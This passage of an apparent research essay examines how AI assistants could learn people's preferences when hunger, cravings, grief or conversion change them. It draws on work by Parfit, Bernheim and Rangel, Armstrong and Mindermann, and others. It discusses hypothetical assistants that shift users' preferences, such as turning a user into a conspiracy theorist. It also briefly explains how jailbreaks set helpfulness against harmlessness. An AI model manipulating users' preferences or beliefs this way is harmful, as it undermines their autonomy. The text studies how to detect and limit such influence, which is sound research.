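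A deeper problem is that reflection may lead to different results depending on where the person starts. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and risk, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't treat both sets of values as equal if he now thinks the later ones worthless, and has to give priority to what he now believes is justified. If he expects to become wiser and knows what he will then think, he has in effect already changed his mind, but if he expects to become corrupted, he will discount his later opinions. In twenty years, he could defend his new values in the same way.

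He might instead doubt that his present values are especially likely to be right. Parfit points out that this doubt would require him to give equal weight both to his own future values and to the values of other people who seem as likely to be right as he is.

Asking people to choose between their own choices doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider a person who picks x over y on the day itself but y over x the day before. She has to decide the day before or earlier which of these choices should count. She is then also deciding at a distance from the reward, so her decision can't show whether she judges better from a distance or up close. Asking her to make a further choice about that decision would raise the same question.

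Reflection still helps identify errors. If hungry Alice and rested Alice agree once each has the facts and time to think, their earlier disagreement was an error, and the modeller doesn't have to include it in θ. If the young man and his older self each reflect carefully and still disagree, the modeller has good reason to give them different values of θ.

### Conditions of choice and conditions of experience

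Bernheim and Rangel want to judge people's welfare by their choices without first working out their true preferences. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition may affect what a person chooses, but a planner ignores it when judging the person's welfare. Their examples include when the person chooses, which option is the default, and an irrelevant number the person has seen. They say that x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

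They suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by imagining that someone else makes the decision. If a planner picks a car for a consumer, the car's colour doesn't change, so colour is a feature of the option. But if she is tempted only when she makes the choice herself, on the spot, that condition no longer holds once the planner decides, so it is an ancillary condition.

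They class hunger as a state that matters to welfare, and they would describe a meal plan by what the person eats in each possible state of hunger. The delegation test gives a more detailed answer for Mira. Her hunger when the soup arrives stays the same if the assistant orders for her, so it belongs in the evaluated state. Her hunger when she orders would no longer affect the choice, because the assistant is not hungry, so it belongs in the preference parameter. This agrees with the best reading of Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment.

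The test works less well for Bob. His condition when he judges is also a condition of choice, so the test groups it with Mira's hunger when she orders. If a modeller treats both as ancillary, then neither exposure nor its absence is unambiguously chosen for Bob, just as neither fruit nor crisps is for someone who picks crisps only when hungry. P* then gives no guidance in either case. Like Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD, it requires unanimity, and it does not distinguish disagreement caused by a change of values from disagreement caused by a passing appetite.

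Bernheim and Rangel can break some of these ties by discarding choices in which a person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this isn't evidence that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use similarly disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user meets cues associated with the drug. They would therefore judge the user's welfare by choices made without those cues, such as commitments made in advance. If the neuroscience is right, this gives a principled reason to treat part of a craving as error. It would not help with a convert who understands her options.

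They accept that analysts may draw the line between options and ancillary conditions in different places, and they say their method works wherever it falls. That flexibility is useful for comparing policies, but it makes the method less helpful to a modeller who is trying to work out where the line belongs.

### Verdicts on other times

The next criterion combines cross-state evaluation with Parfit's question about persistence, though none of these writers proposes it. On this criterion, a condition belongs in θ if the judgments a person makes while in it deserve some weight in evaluating times when she is not in it. Mira's judgment of tomorrow's breakfast, made while she is full, deserves no such weight, but a religious convert's judgment of her earlier life may deserve some. If the convert now thinks she treated people badly in those years, the fact that it didn't bother her then doesn't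 show that she is wrong.

One way to apply the criterion is to remind the person of the difference between the two times. If someone points out to Mira that she will be hungry in the morning, she will probably order more. If someone reminds the convert that she had no faith in those days, she will say she knows and keep her judgement. Parfit's question applies only to desires that may lapse before the event, while a reminder also works for judgements about the past.

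The criterion has two weaknesses. First, a reminder shows whether a person will withdraw her verdict, but not whether she should. Someone in a deep depression may insist that nothing was ever worth doing and that her recovery will make no difference, but that doesn't make her a good judge of the years before she was ill. Second, "a claim to be heard" is a moral notion, so people who disagree about religion may disagree about whether the convert has one.

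Claims can be one-sided too. A smoker's calm verdict on the hours when she craves cigarettes seems to deserve a hearing, while the verdict she reaches during a craving has little to tell us about her calm hours. The criterion therefore needs an extra rule for comparing two conditions:

| Who has a claim to be heard about times spent in the other condition | Where the condition goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
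| Neither | Evaluated state, with each condition deciding for its own times | Hungry and full |
| Only one | Evaluated state, scored throughout by the reward function of the condition with the claim | Calm and craving |
| Both | Preference parameter | Before and after a conversion |

In the middle case, the calm smoker's reward function must take craving as an input, because she can recognise that a craving is unpleasant while it lasts. The craving smoker's statements about other times count as feedback error.

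Finally, whether a condition belongs in the preference parameter can depend on the topic being judged. Mira's fullness disqualifies her from deciding how much breakfast to order, but someone who has just eaten too much may be the best judge of whether to have a third helping. A modeller may therefore have to classify a condition separately for each topic, which makes the model larger and the work slower.

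### Seven cases

The next table applies the criteria to seven conditions. A "yes" in any of the first four columns after the condition favours putting that condition in the preference parameter. The fifth column shows whether Bernheim and Rangel's method would keep the choices a person makes in that condition as evidence about her welfare. Most entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Condition | Lasting? | Fundamental? | Wanted even if the desire lapses? | Endorsed on reflection? | Choices kept as evidence? | Heard about other times? |
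|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | No | Depends how we describe the meal | No | Not for later meals | Not if it distorts a forecast | No |
| Craving | Short episodes that recur | Often | Usually not | Often not | Not when drug cues trigger it | No |
| Depression | Often | Sometimes | Often | Rarely after recovery | Only if she can take in her options | Doubtful |
| Grief | Often | Often | In part | Usually | Yes | About the person who died |
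| Infatuation | Rarely | Often | Lovers say so | Often not | Unless it hides the facts | Disputed |
| Religious conversion | Usually | Varies between believers | Yes | By the convert | Yes | Yes |
| View changed by persuasion | Varies | Usually not | Usually | If the arguments hold up | Unless someone misled her | If the arguments hold up |

The criteria largely agree about hunger and nearly agree about conversion. The only real doubt about conversion concerns the believer who learns from her faith how to pursue a good she already wanted. Her change looks like a change of belief, no matter how much it alters her life.

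The criteria conflict more sharply in cases of persuasion. A voter who now opposes a higher minimum wage wants it defeated even if she later changes her mind, so her desire is unconditional. But if she opposes it only because she expects job losses, her preference is derived and would disappear if she learned that there would be no job losses. The modeller should follow the criterion of fundamentality here, because the voter would want her view to change with the facts.

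Grief and depression can last equally long and can both change fundamental preferences, so they are easier to tell apart by how people judge them afterwards. People who have recovered from depression often say that the illness distorted their judgement, while few people who have recovered from a bereavement think they were wrong to mourn. The modeller still has to decide separately whether each of a grieving person's wishes belongs in the state or the preference parameter, because some may depend on the grief and others may not. Suppose Mira, after her grandmother's death, tells the assistant to keep her grandmother's letters and to cancel her choir membership for good. She would want the letters kept even if her grief faded. Her wish to avoid singing probably depends on the grief, so the assistant would do better to suspend the membership.

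Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person whose anxiety attacks are both very unpleasant and mentally paralysing, and their approach is helpful for depression too. They advise the analyst to try to predict what she would choose if she had the same feelings but could still think clearly, rather than substitute the choices of a calm person, who would not have those feelings. This puts her distress in the evaluated state and the disruption of her judgement in feedback error. Similarly, a depressed person's wish for a quiet evening may be a sound response to how she feels, even if her belief that her friends dislike her is an error.

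Some smokers hate their cravings and others are content to have them. The reflection criterion separates these cases, while the fundamentality criterion treats them alike. For the reluctant smoker, most of the evidence supports scoring her life by her calm evaluation, including the relief a cigarette would bring. The contented smoker's calm evaluation is also favourable, so there may be no conflict between it and her craving.

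Infatuation is the hardest case in the table. Infatuated people mean their promises, and often nobody can identify a fact they have wrong. When they reflect a year later, they may favour whichever condition they are in by then. A cautious modeller could put infatuation in θ, so that an assistant that causes it counts as influencing the person, and leave open how far the assistant should follow what the person wants while it lasts.

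### Diana and Bob

Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise when she is tired, is a harder case for these criteria because her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the person could have. Both problems are ambiguous in this sense, because Diana's tired reward function favours leaving her alone and her energised one favours nudging her. They conclude that the formal structure alone sometimes can't identify the right objective, since the same influence can look desirable when the story changes.

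The argument is sound if we consider only Diana's and Bob's scores and transitions. The assistant causes the change in both cases, so even a rule against AI-caused changes wouldn't distinguish them. Anyone who wants to treat Diana and Bob differently has to use some other fact.

Some of the criteria above do not distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Tired Diana objects to nudges even at times when she would be energised, and natural Bob objects to exposure even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, so the answer to Parfit's question about persistence is the same in both cases. Duration does not distinguish them either, because being energised and being a conspiracy theorist both last exactly as long as the assistant keeps producing them.

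A reminder might distinguish tired Diana's case from natural Bob's. Many tired people, when reminded that they will be glad of a run once they have started, agree and get ready to go. Telling natural Bob that he will enjoy conspiracy theories once he believes them gives him another reason to avoid them. But if tired Diana's scores already include what she would say after the reminder, then she still objects after hearing it, and the two cases are alike again. A modeller who finds her objection unreasonable would need a reason from outside her scores.

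We can better distinguish the two cases by looking at beliefs. Conspiracy-theorist Bob wants more exposure partly because he has come to believe falsehoods, and correct information might change his mind. Energised Diana needn't have acquired any false beliefs. Endorsement under correct information and Bernheim and Rangel's rule about misunderstood options both reflect this difference. We can check that it matters by changing the stories. The trainer's influence would look much worse if it had energised Diana by lying to her about her health. If Bob merely came to enjoy conspiracy theories as fiction, his change would look fairly harmless.

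### Separate limits for beliefs and preferences

Kanwal and Tran build this difference into their model. Constructive Alignment has a world state x_t, a preference state θ_t and a belief state b_t. The assistant takes an action a_t within an interaction structure m_t, which covers how it presents information and asks for input. All three states change together:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).

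The preference state has layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. The system seeks to increase its estimate of R*(τ), the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory τ. Kanwal and Tran then restrict how it may do so by five requirements, which they call meta-preferences:

| Requirement | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between layers of preference over the trajectory |
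| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction with the trajectory, judged by the preferences she has at the end |
| Bounded influence | How far and how fast her preferences move from a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Error in the beliefs that shape her preferences, which must not be expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Actions that close off her options when the system is unsure what she wants |

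R* takes the whole trajectory as input, including θ_t and b_t, so in the terms used so far, Kanwal and Tran place every internal fact in the state that one fixed function evaluates. Calling one of these facts a preference matters mainly because that determines which limits apply when the system changes it.

Suppose the distance between each person's two conditions is one unit and the assistant acts three times. Bob's and Diana's preferences each differ from the baseline by one unit at three successive times, for a total of 3. Any budget small enough to protect Bob therefore also prevents the trainer from energising Diana. Epistemic integrity does distinguish the two cases, because exposure increases the errors in Bob's beliefs, while exercise needn't increase any in Diana's. The Carroll model has no separate place to record this.

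Reflective endorsement offers Bob little protection because it evaluates the trajectory by his final preferences, and by then he approves of having become a conspiracy theorist. The assistant that soothed Alice can even score better on inner coherence, since she stops feeling torn once she no longer cares about her health. Kanwal and Tran intend bounded influence to catch such cases and the requirements to work together.

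Bounded influence also has a gap, because it compares only the average preference state under the system's policy with the average under the baseline. Suppose a recommender pushes a moderate voter the same distance to the left or to the right with equal probability. The average doesn't move, so the measured influence is zero, although the voter certainly ends up at an extreme. Carroll and colleagues compare whole probability distributions, so their definition would detect the change. Kanwal and Tran could close the gap in the same way, by measuring the distance between distributions.

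The limit on belief errors is also narrow. Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors and advise caution where the evidence is poor. A chatbot could turn a voter against a policy by repeatedly drawing her attention to one true fact without violating this limit.

The larger problem is that the limits depend on the classification they were supposed to help with. Kanwal and Tran count hunger as an influence on preference. Suppose being full is also one unit away from being hungry. An assistant that gives Mira breakfast, and so keeps her full for three hours when she would otherwise have been hungry, then uses as much of its influence budget as it would by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A designer can avoid this by giving hunger almost no weight when measuring distance, but would need one of the earlier criteria to justify that weight.

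Kanwal and Tran acknowledge leaving the layers, distances, tolerances and baseline for others to choose. They note that the right baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor, and that comparing with no intervention works badly for addiction, where the existing path is harmful. Their proposal is most useful for requiring designers to set separate limits on changing what people believe and changing what they want. A system can't observe beliefs or wants directly, so to enforce those limits it would have to estimate both from behaviour, feedback and language.

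## Learning the division from human feedback

An assistant has to distinguish what Mira believes from what she wants in order to set separate limits on changing each, and its only evidence is her behaviour and her answers. If she refuses soup, she may be full, suspicious of it or vegetarian, or she may want it and be refusing by mistake. Watching her for longer helps only if the developer already assumes something about how her wants lead to her choices.

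### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this even for a learner that knows what a person would do in every situation. The paper describes her by a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into behaviour, including her biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) is the policy she follows. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces her actual policy.

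Suppose Mira takes soup when she is hungry and refuses it when she is full. Both of these descriptions fit:

- Soup is worth +6 when she is hungry and −2 when she is full, and she picks the better option.
- Soup is worth −6 when she is hungry and +2 when she is full, and she picks the worse option.

Hardly anyone would take the second description seriously. But we have the same freedom when deciding whether to put hunger in the state or the preference parameter, and in that case the competing descriptions are all sensible.

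| Where hunger goes | What soup is worth to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated state | +6 when hungry, −2 when full | She picks the better option |
| Preference parameter | +6 under one reward function, −2 under another | She picks the better option by the function she has now |
| Feedback error | Always +6 | She chooses well when hungry and wrongly refuses when full |
| Feedback error | Always −2 | She chooses well when full and wrongly gives in when hungry |

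An assistant that accepts the third row will serve her soup after lunch, and one that accepts the fourth will never serve it. Nothing she does can show which row is right, because all four predict the same behaviour.

Other gaps in what behaviour reveals are less serious. Adding a constant to a reward function, or doubling it, doesn't change the best policy. If several reward functions explain what an ideally rational person does in one environment, a learner can watch her in others. Neither fact helps here. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how badly an assistant could do if it doesn't know the reward function. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible. If the only options were soup and nothing, and the assistant had no idea which Mira wanted, it could do no better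 than toss a coin.

### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given any pair that fits, a program can apply p to R to get the person's policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into a trivial pair. In one such pair, she wants nothing and follows the policy regardless. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for taking the policy's action and 0 for any other, and always takes the largest immediate reward. The trivial pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

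The pair we would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. But they also show, without relying on the conjecture, that reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function takes only a few lines, so simplicity cannot distinguish what Mira wants from its exact opposite.

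### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge what others want and when they are making mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. The two call these normative assumptions because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

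The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption of this kind. It lets a developer infer the difference in scores from how often Mira takes the soup, but only by treating every steady influence on her choices as part of what she wants. This rules out the two rows of the table in which hunger's effect is an error. A developer could instead learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, such as a chess game Mira is trying to win, and assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. That would be a poor assumption if she plays chess carefully but eats without thinking.

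Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still learning to act well. They assume either that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time, or that her behaviour converges to Boltzmann rationality. They prove guarantees for several ways of inferring her reward function and show that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Under assumptions like these, Mira's first visits to bad restaurants in a new town needn't mean that she likes bad food. But if her tastes change while she gets to know the town, a method that infers a single reward function may treat the change as learning.

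### Inferring beliefs and temptation together with preferences

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two ways in which people depart from the best plan. A person may have false beliefs, and she may discount the future so steeply that she abandons her own plans. In the model, she chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(α·EU), where EU is the action's expected utility given her beliefs and α measures how consistently she picks the action with the highest EU. She multiplies a utility d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k is her discount rate.

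Such discounting can reverse a person's preference when a payoff gets closer, as in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment. A naive person does not foresee the reversal, while a sophisticated person foresees it and plans around it.

In their test problem, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a doughnut shop gives 10 and then −5, while a vegetarian café gives 2 and then 8, so the totals are 5 for the doughnut shop and 10 for the café. If the discount rate k is 1 and she starts six steps from the doughnut shop and nine from the café, their discounted values are 0.80 and 0.93, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop. When she reaches its door, the café is still three steps away, and the discounted values are now 7.5 for the doughnut shop and 2.1 for the café. A naive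 walker goes in, whereas a sophisticated one may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

The algorithm starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and calculates how probable the observed path is under each combination. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations are most probable. Often several remain plausible. If the walker takes a longer route to the café that passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. The algorithm gives noodles a high utility only in the combinations where she believed the shop was open, so its conclusions about her beliefs and her preferences depend on each other.

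Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and saw evidence that she liked the café. They rated explanations highest when she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, 71 people knew nothing about her beliefs or tastes and wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs or a preference for a particular shop more often than temptation, and the model also ranked these explanations higher.

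The last experiment showed three lunches, two at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54 per cent judged that she preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. A more basic problem is that the walker was a drawing, so she had no real preferences to check these answers against. Agreement with human judges shows that the algorithm relies on some of the same normative assumptions they do, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

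### What a reward model learns when a variable is missing

Developers who train AI assistants seldom model beliefs or temptation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what an ordinary reward model learns when these are left out. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's hunger, the day of the week, the instructions she received or which rater she is. An option a has utility u(a, z) in context z, and the rater picks the option with the higher utility in her context. Random lapses count as part of z.

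They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. Suppose Mira, who eats meat and trusts the soup, is full for 60 per cent of her choices, nobody records her hunger, and the menu may include cold leftover soup. The percentages below allow for Bradley–Terry noise.

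| | Soup | Nothing | Cold leftover soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when hungry | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| Score when full | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Average score | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Chance of winning if the menu is soup or nothing | 47% | 53% | |
| Average chance of winning if the menu has all three | 69% | 57% | 24% |

With two options, the reward model ranks "nothing" above "soup", although soup is better for Mira on average, because the ranking depends mostly on how often she prefers soup and little on how much she wants it when she is hungry. Once the developer adds leftovers to the menu, the model ranks soup highest, even though Mira's preferences between soup and nothing haven't changed. A model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings would learn her average ratings instead, but those would include any increase caused by a good mood.

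The same effect can harm people whose needs are unusual. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the assistant to omit the grant, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who depend on it. Because the reward model in effect combines raters' comparisons as votes, raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

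Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score, and then measure how much of the variation the recorded inputs explain. If hunger is missing from the data, soup should get a wide spread of scores and the option of nothing should get a narrow one. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The method had no record of which goal each rater used, but it still detected the hidden context and gave uncertain scores where the goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, work by setting those goals against each other. When the researchers marked down responses with uncertain scores, the reward model favoured jailbroken responses much less often.

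This is a useful warning that something is missing, but the width of the spread doesn't show what, since hunger, suspicion, or a second rater with different tastes could each produce the same spread.

### Learning a hidden state from total scores

Some hidden variables follow from events the developer has recorded, as Mira's hunger partly follows from her meals. Early and colleagues try to learn such a variable from a single score for each sequence of events. They write the total score as

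G = the sum over t of R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), with h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t),

where h is the hidden state and δ is the rule by which it changes. They fit R, δ and the starting value of h together, to make the predicted totals as close as possible to the recorded ones. For δ they use an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The hidden state can depend on events but can't affect them, like a spectator's mood at a match.

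They built five simulated tasks in which the agent's current position does not determine its reward. In Timer, the agent loses a point for each step it spends in a treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point for each step there afterwards. In Moving, the zone slides from side to side. In Key, the treasure is worthless until the agent has collected a key, and in Charger, its value grows with the time the agent has spent charging. The fifth task is a modified Lunar Lander game in which a spacecraft must stay on its pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. The next table gives the mean squared errors for Key, averaged over ten runs.

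| Model | Error in the total score | Error in the reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, trained to output only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, trained to output a reward for each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step as a direct input to the reward | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model in the second row predicts the totals best but is barely better than the memoryless model at assigning reward to the right steps. A good fit to a person's overall ratings is therefore weak evidence that a model captures what she was responding to.

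The model in the last row did best on average across the tasks, and agents trained on its rewards came closest to matching agents that had the true rewards and hidden states. In Timer and Lunar Lander they did better than those agents, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use than the true hidden states. The model's accuracy declined gradually when the researchers swapped some of the labels. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent before it did as badly as the memoryless model with correct labels. The Lunar Lander reward-model errors come from only the best five of ten runs, because many of the others got stuck early in training. All the labels came from programmed rules, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with people, who rarely give precise totals.

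Early and colleagues point out that the hidden state could be in the evaluator's mind or in a part of the environment that only the evaluator can see, and that the mathematics is the same either way. Suppose Mira's ratings of soup fall during the day. The hidden variable could be her fullness or the temperature of a pot that the assistant has no sensor for. Both can follow the same rule δ and produce the same totals, so a developer who finds an accurate h still doesn't know whether it belongs to the world state or to Mira.

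The method also does not separate preference from error. Early and colleagues suggest that h might represent, among other things, a user's changing mood or the tendency to judge an experience by its peak and its end. They ask whether an assistant that learns this tendency should plan holidays around a few memorable moments or correct for the bias, but they leave the question to others.

### Hidden states that depend on the whole past

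Kausik and colleagues let the hidden state u_h at step h depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner never sees the reward r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h), but at certain steps it receives feedback whose probabilities depend on the reward, such as a "yes" that is more likely when the reward is high.

The learner never sees the hidden states, so it can't learn the rule w by which they produce one another. Let g_h be the probability distribution of u_h given only the observed history of states and actions. Kausik and colleagues prove that replacing w with g leaves the expected total reward of every policy the same, so the learner doesn't need w. At each step, fixing the observed history also fixes the state and action, so the expected reward depends only on how likely each hidden state is. Averaging over histories and summing over steps then gives the policy's value.

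If Mira's last meal was three hours ago and there is a 70 per cent chance that she is hungry, soup is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−2) = 3.6 on average. This holds whether her appetite returns on a schedule or comes and goes at random, provided that both accounts give 70 per cent after this history. If they also agree after every other history, the lemma implies that they give every policy the same value. A planner therefore doesn't need to know which account is right, but someone who wants to know how Mira's mind works can't tell the two accounts apart by the values they give to policies.

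The learner needs to remember the past in some form. Kausik and colleagues give an example in which the best policy with memory earns 1, while no policy without memory earns more than 0.75. The crudest solution is to treat each complete history as a separate state. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 40¹⁰ possible histories, or about ten thousand trillion, and the learner would have to learn separately what follows each one. But in this model the next visible state depends only on the current visible state and action, so the learner needs to cover only 40 combinations. Their algorithms learn these transitions once and use the history only to estimate rewards. The effort of learning transitions then grows polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

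Estimating the rewards can still take many trials. Their example is a combination lock that may click after each digit, but only if every digit so far is correct. The hidden state is the sequence entered so far. A six-digit lock with ten options per digit has a million combinations, yet someone who can always hear the click needs at most 60 trials, ten for each digit. The algorithms just described don't use the clicks this way because they learn the reward at each step separately. A method that links its estimates at successive steps can, even with whole histories as input. If the only feedback comes after the last digit, the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of digits for any algorithm. A developer who suspects that Mira's mood builds up over a dinner would therefore do better to ask about each course than only once at the end.

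### Inferring changing priorities

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) treats priorities as the hidden variable. Its agent has several objectives and a set of weights ω that add up to 1. A neural network takes the last few states as input and outputs a probability distribution over the weights. The agent draws several candidate sets of weights from this distribution and acts on the one with the highest predicted weighted value. Further terms in training keep the weights nearly equal unless the evidence favours a change, and shift them towards objectives on which the agent is currently receiving reward.

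In one test, the agent waits in line for food and has to balance fairness against its falling energy. In the other, it crosses a maze while deadlines shorten, hazards spread or energy becomes scarce.

| Method | Success in the queue | Success in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Hand-written rules for changing the weights | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Weights supplied according to events | 25.1% | 0.0% |
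| Inferred weights | 40.0% | 59.0% |

These are large improvements, and the inferred weights shifted sensibly after each event. But the weights are the agent's own priorities, and the experiments include no human feedback. The method also assumes that weights are more probable when they give a higher weighted return, which would be risky with a person. Suppose Mira's recent days have provided 8 points of good food and 2 of company. Weights of 0.9 on food and 0.1 on company give 7.4, while weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give 3.8, so the method favours the conclusion that she cares about food, when she may be lonely. Cao and colleagues want their agent to stop prioritising objectives it cannot currently reach, which is useful for crossing a maze but a poor way to find out what a person is missing.

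### Observing the cognitive state

Carroll and colleagues sketch a more direct procedure, Algorithm 1, which pools feedback from people who share a cognitive state. For each value of θ, the pooled feedback yields a reward function R_θ. The developer then estimates the transition function from a record of how people's states have changed.

The procedure requires that people share the same cognitive states and that these states change in the same way in everyone. The data must also cover all the states and the transitions between them. For Mira's sixteen internal states, that means 256 possible transitions for each action. Ten more yes-or-no facts about her would raise the number of states to 16,384.

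The strongest assumption is that the developer can observe θ. If we could observe whether someone is hungry, suspicious or vegetarian, we would already have solved most of the problem of telling these apart. In simulated experiments from 2022, Carroll and other researchers instead inferred θ from each user's history, but they had to assume that they knew how θ determines the reward function, using Boltzmann rationality. So the developer must either measure the internal state or assume how it produces behaviour, and assuming this brings back the problem of the planner.

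An assistant can measure some variables by logging meals, asking Mira what she thinks is in the bowl, or asking about her mood before she gives a rating. It can also change one variable at a time and see what happens. Suppose Mira has refused chicken soup and the developer considers three explanations. The table shows how often she would accept a second offer under each, based on her earlier scores and assuming that she fully believes a label with today's date.

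| Why she refused | After she sees the label | After waiting until she is hungry | If the offer is vegetable soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian, though hungry | Almost never | Almost never | 99.3% |
| Suspects the soup, though hungry | 99.8% | Almost never | 99.3% |
| Full, but eats meat and trusts the soup | 11.9% | 99.8% | 11.9% |

The label and the wait are enough to tell the three apart. The developer also has to try them together, because Mira may be both full and suspicious. In that case she nearly always refuses after either one alone, but accepts 99.8 per cent of the time after both. Someone who tested each change only on its own might conclude that she was a vegetarian who occasionally lapsed.

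Such tests work only if each intervention changes one thing. Mira may take the label as a hint that the assistant wants her to eat, and a long wait may spoil her mood. An experiment can also be a form of influence. Withholding lunch to learn about her appetite is unpleasant, and frightening her to learn how fear affects her ratings would be much worse. The developer can avoid intervening by comparing occasions when her state changed on its own, but several things may have changed at once.

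To decide whether hunger belongs in the evaluated state or the preference parameter, the developer can independently vary Mira's hunger when she orders and her hunger when the food arrives, as Read and van Leeuwen did with snacks. Suppose this shows that being hungry when she orders adds 2 points to her score for tomorrow's soup, however hungry she will be tomorrow. The experiment still can't show whether those 2 points are a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes the learner knows what a person does in every condition, so it still applies after any further experiment of this kind.

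The developer could add the reminder test as an assumption and count a judgement as mistaken if Mira withdraws it. If she takes back the 2 points when told that she will have eaten by then, they go into feedback error, and if she stands by them, they go into θ. The developer can ask Mira whether she accepts this rule, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.
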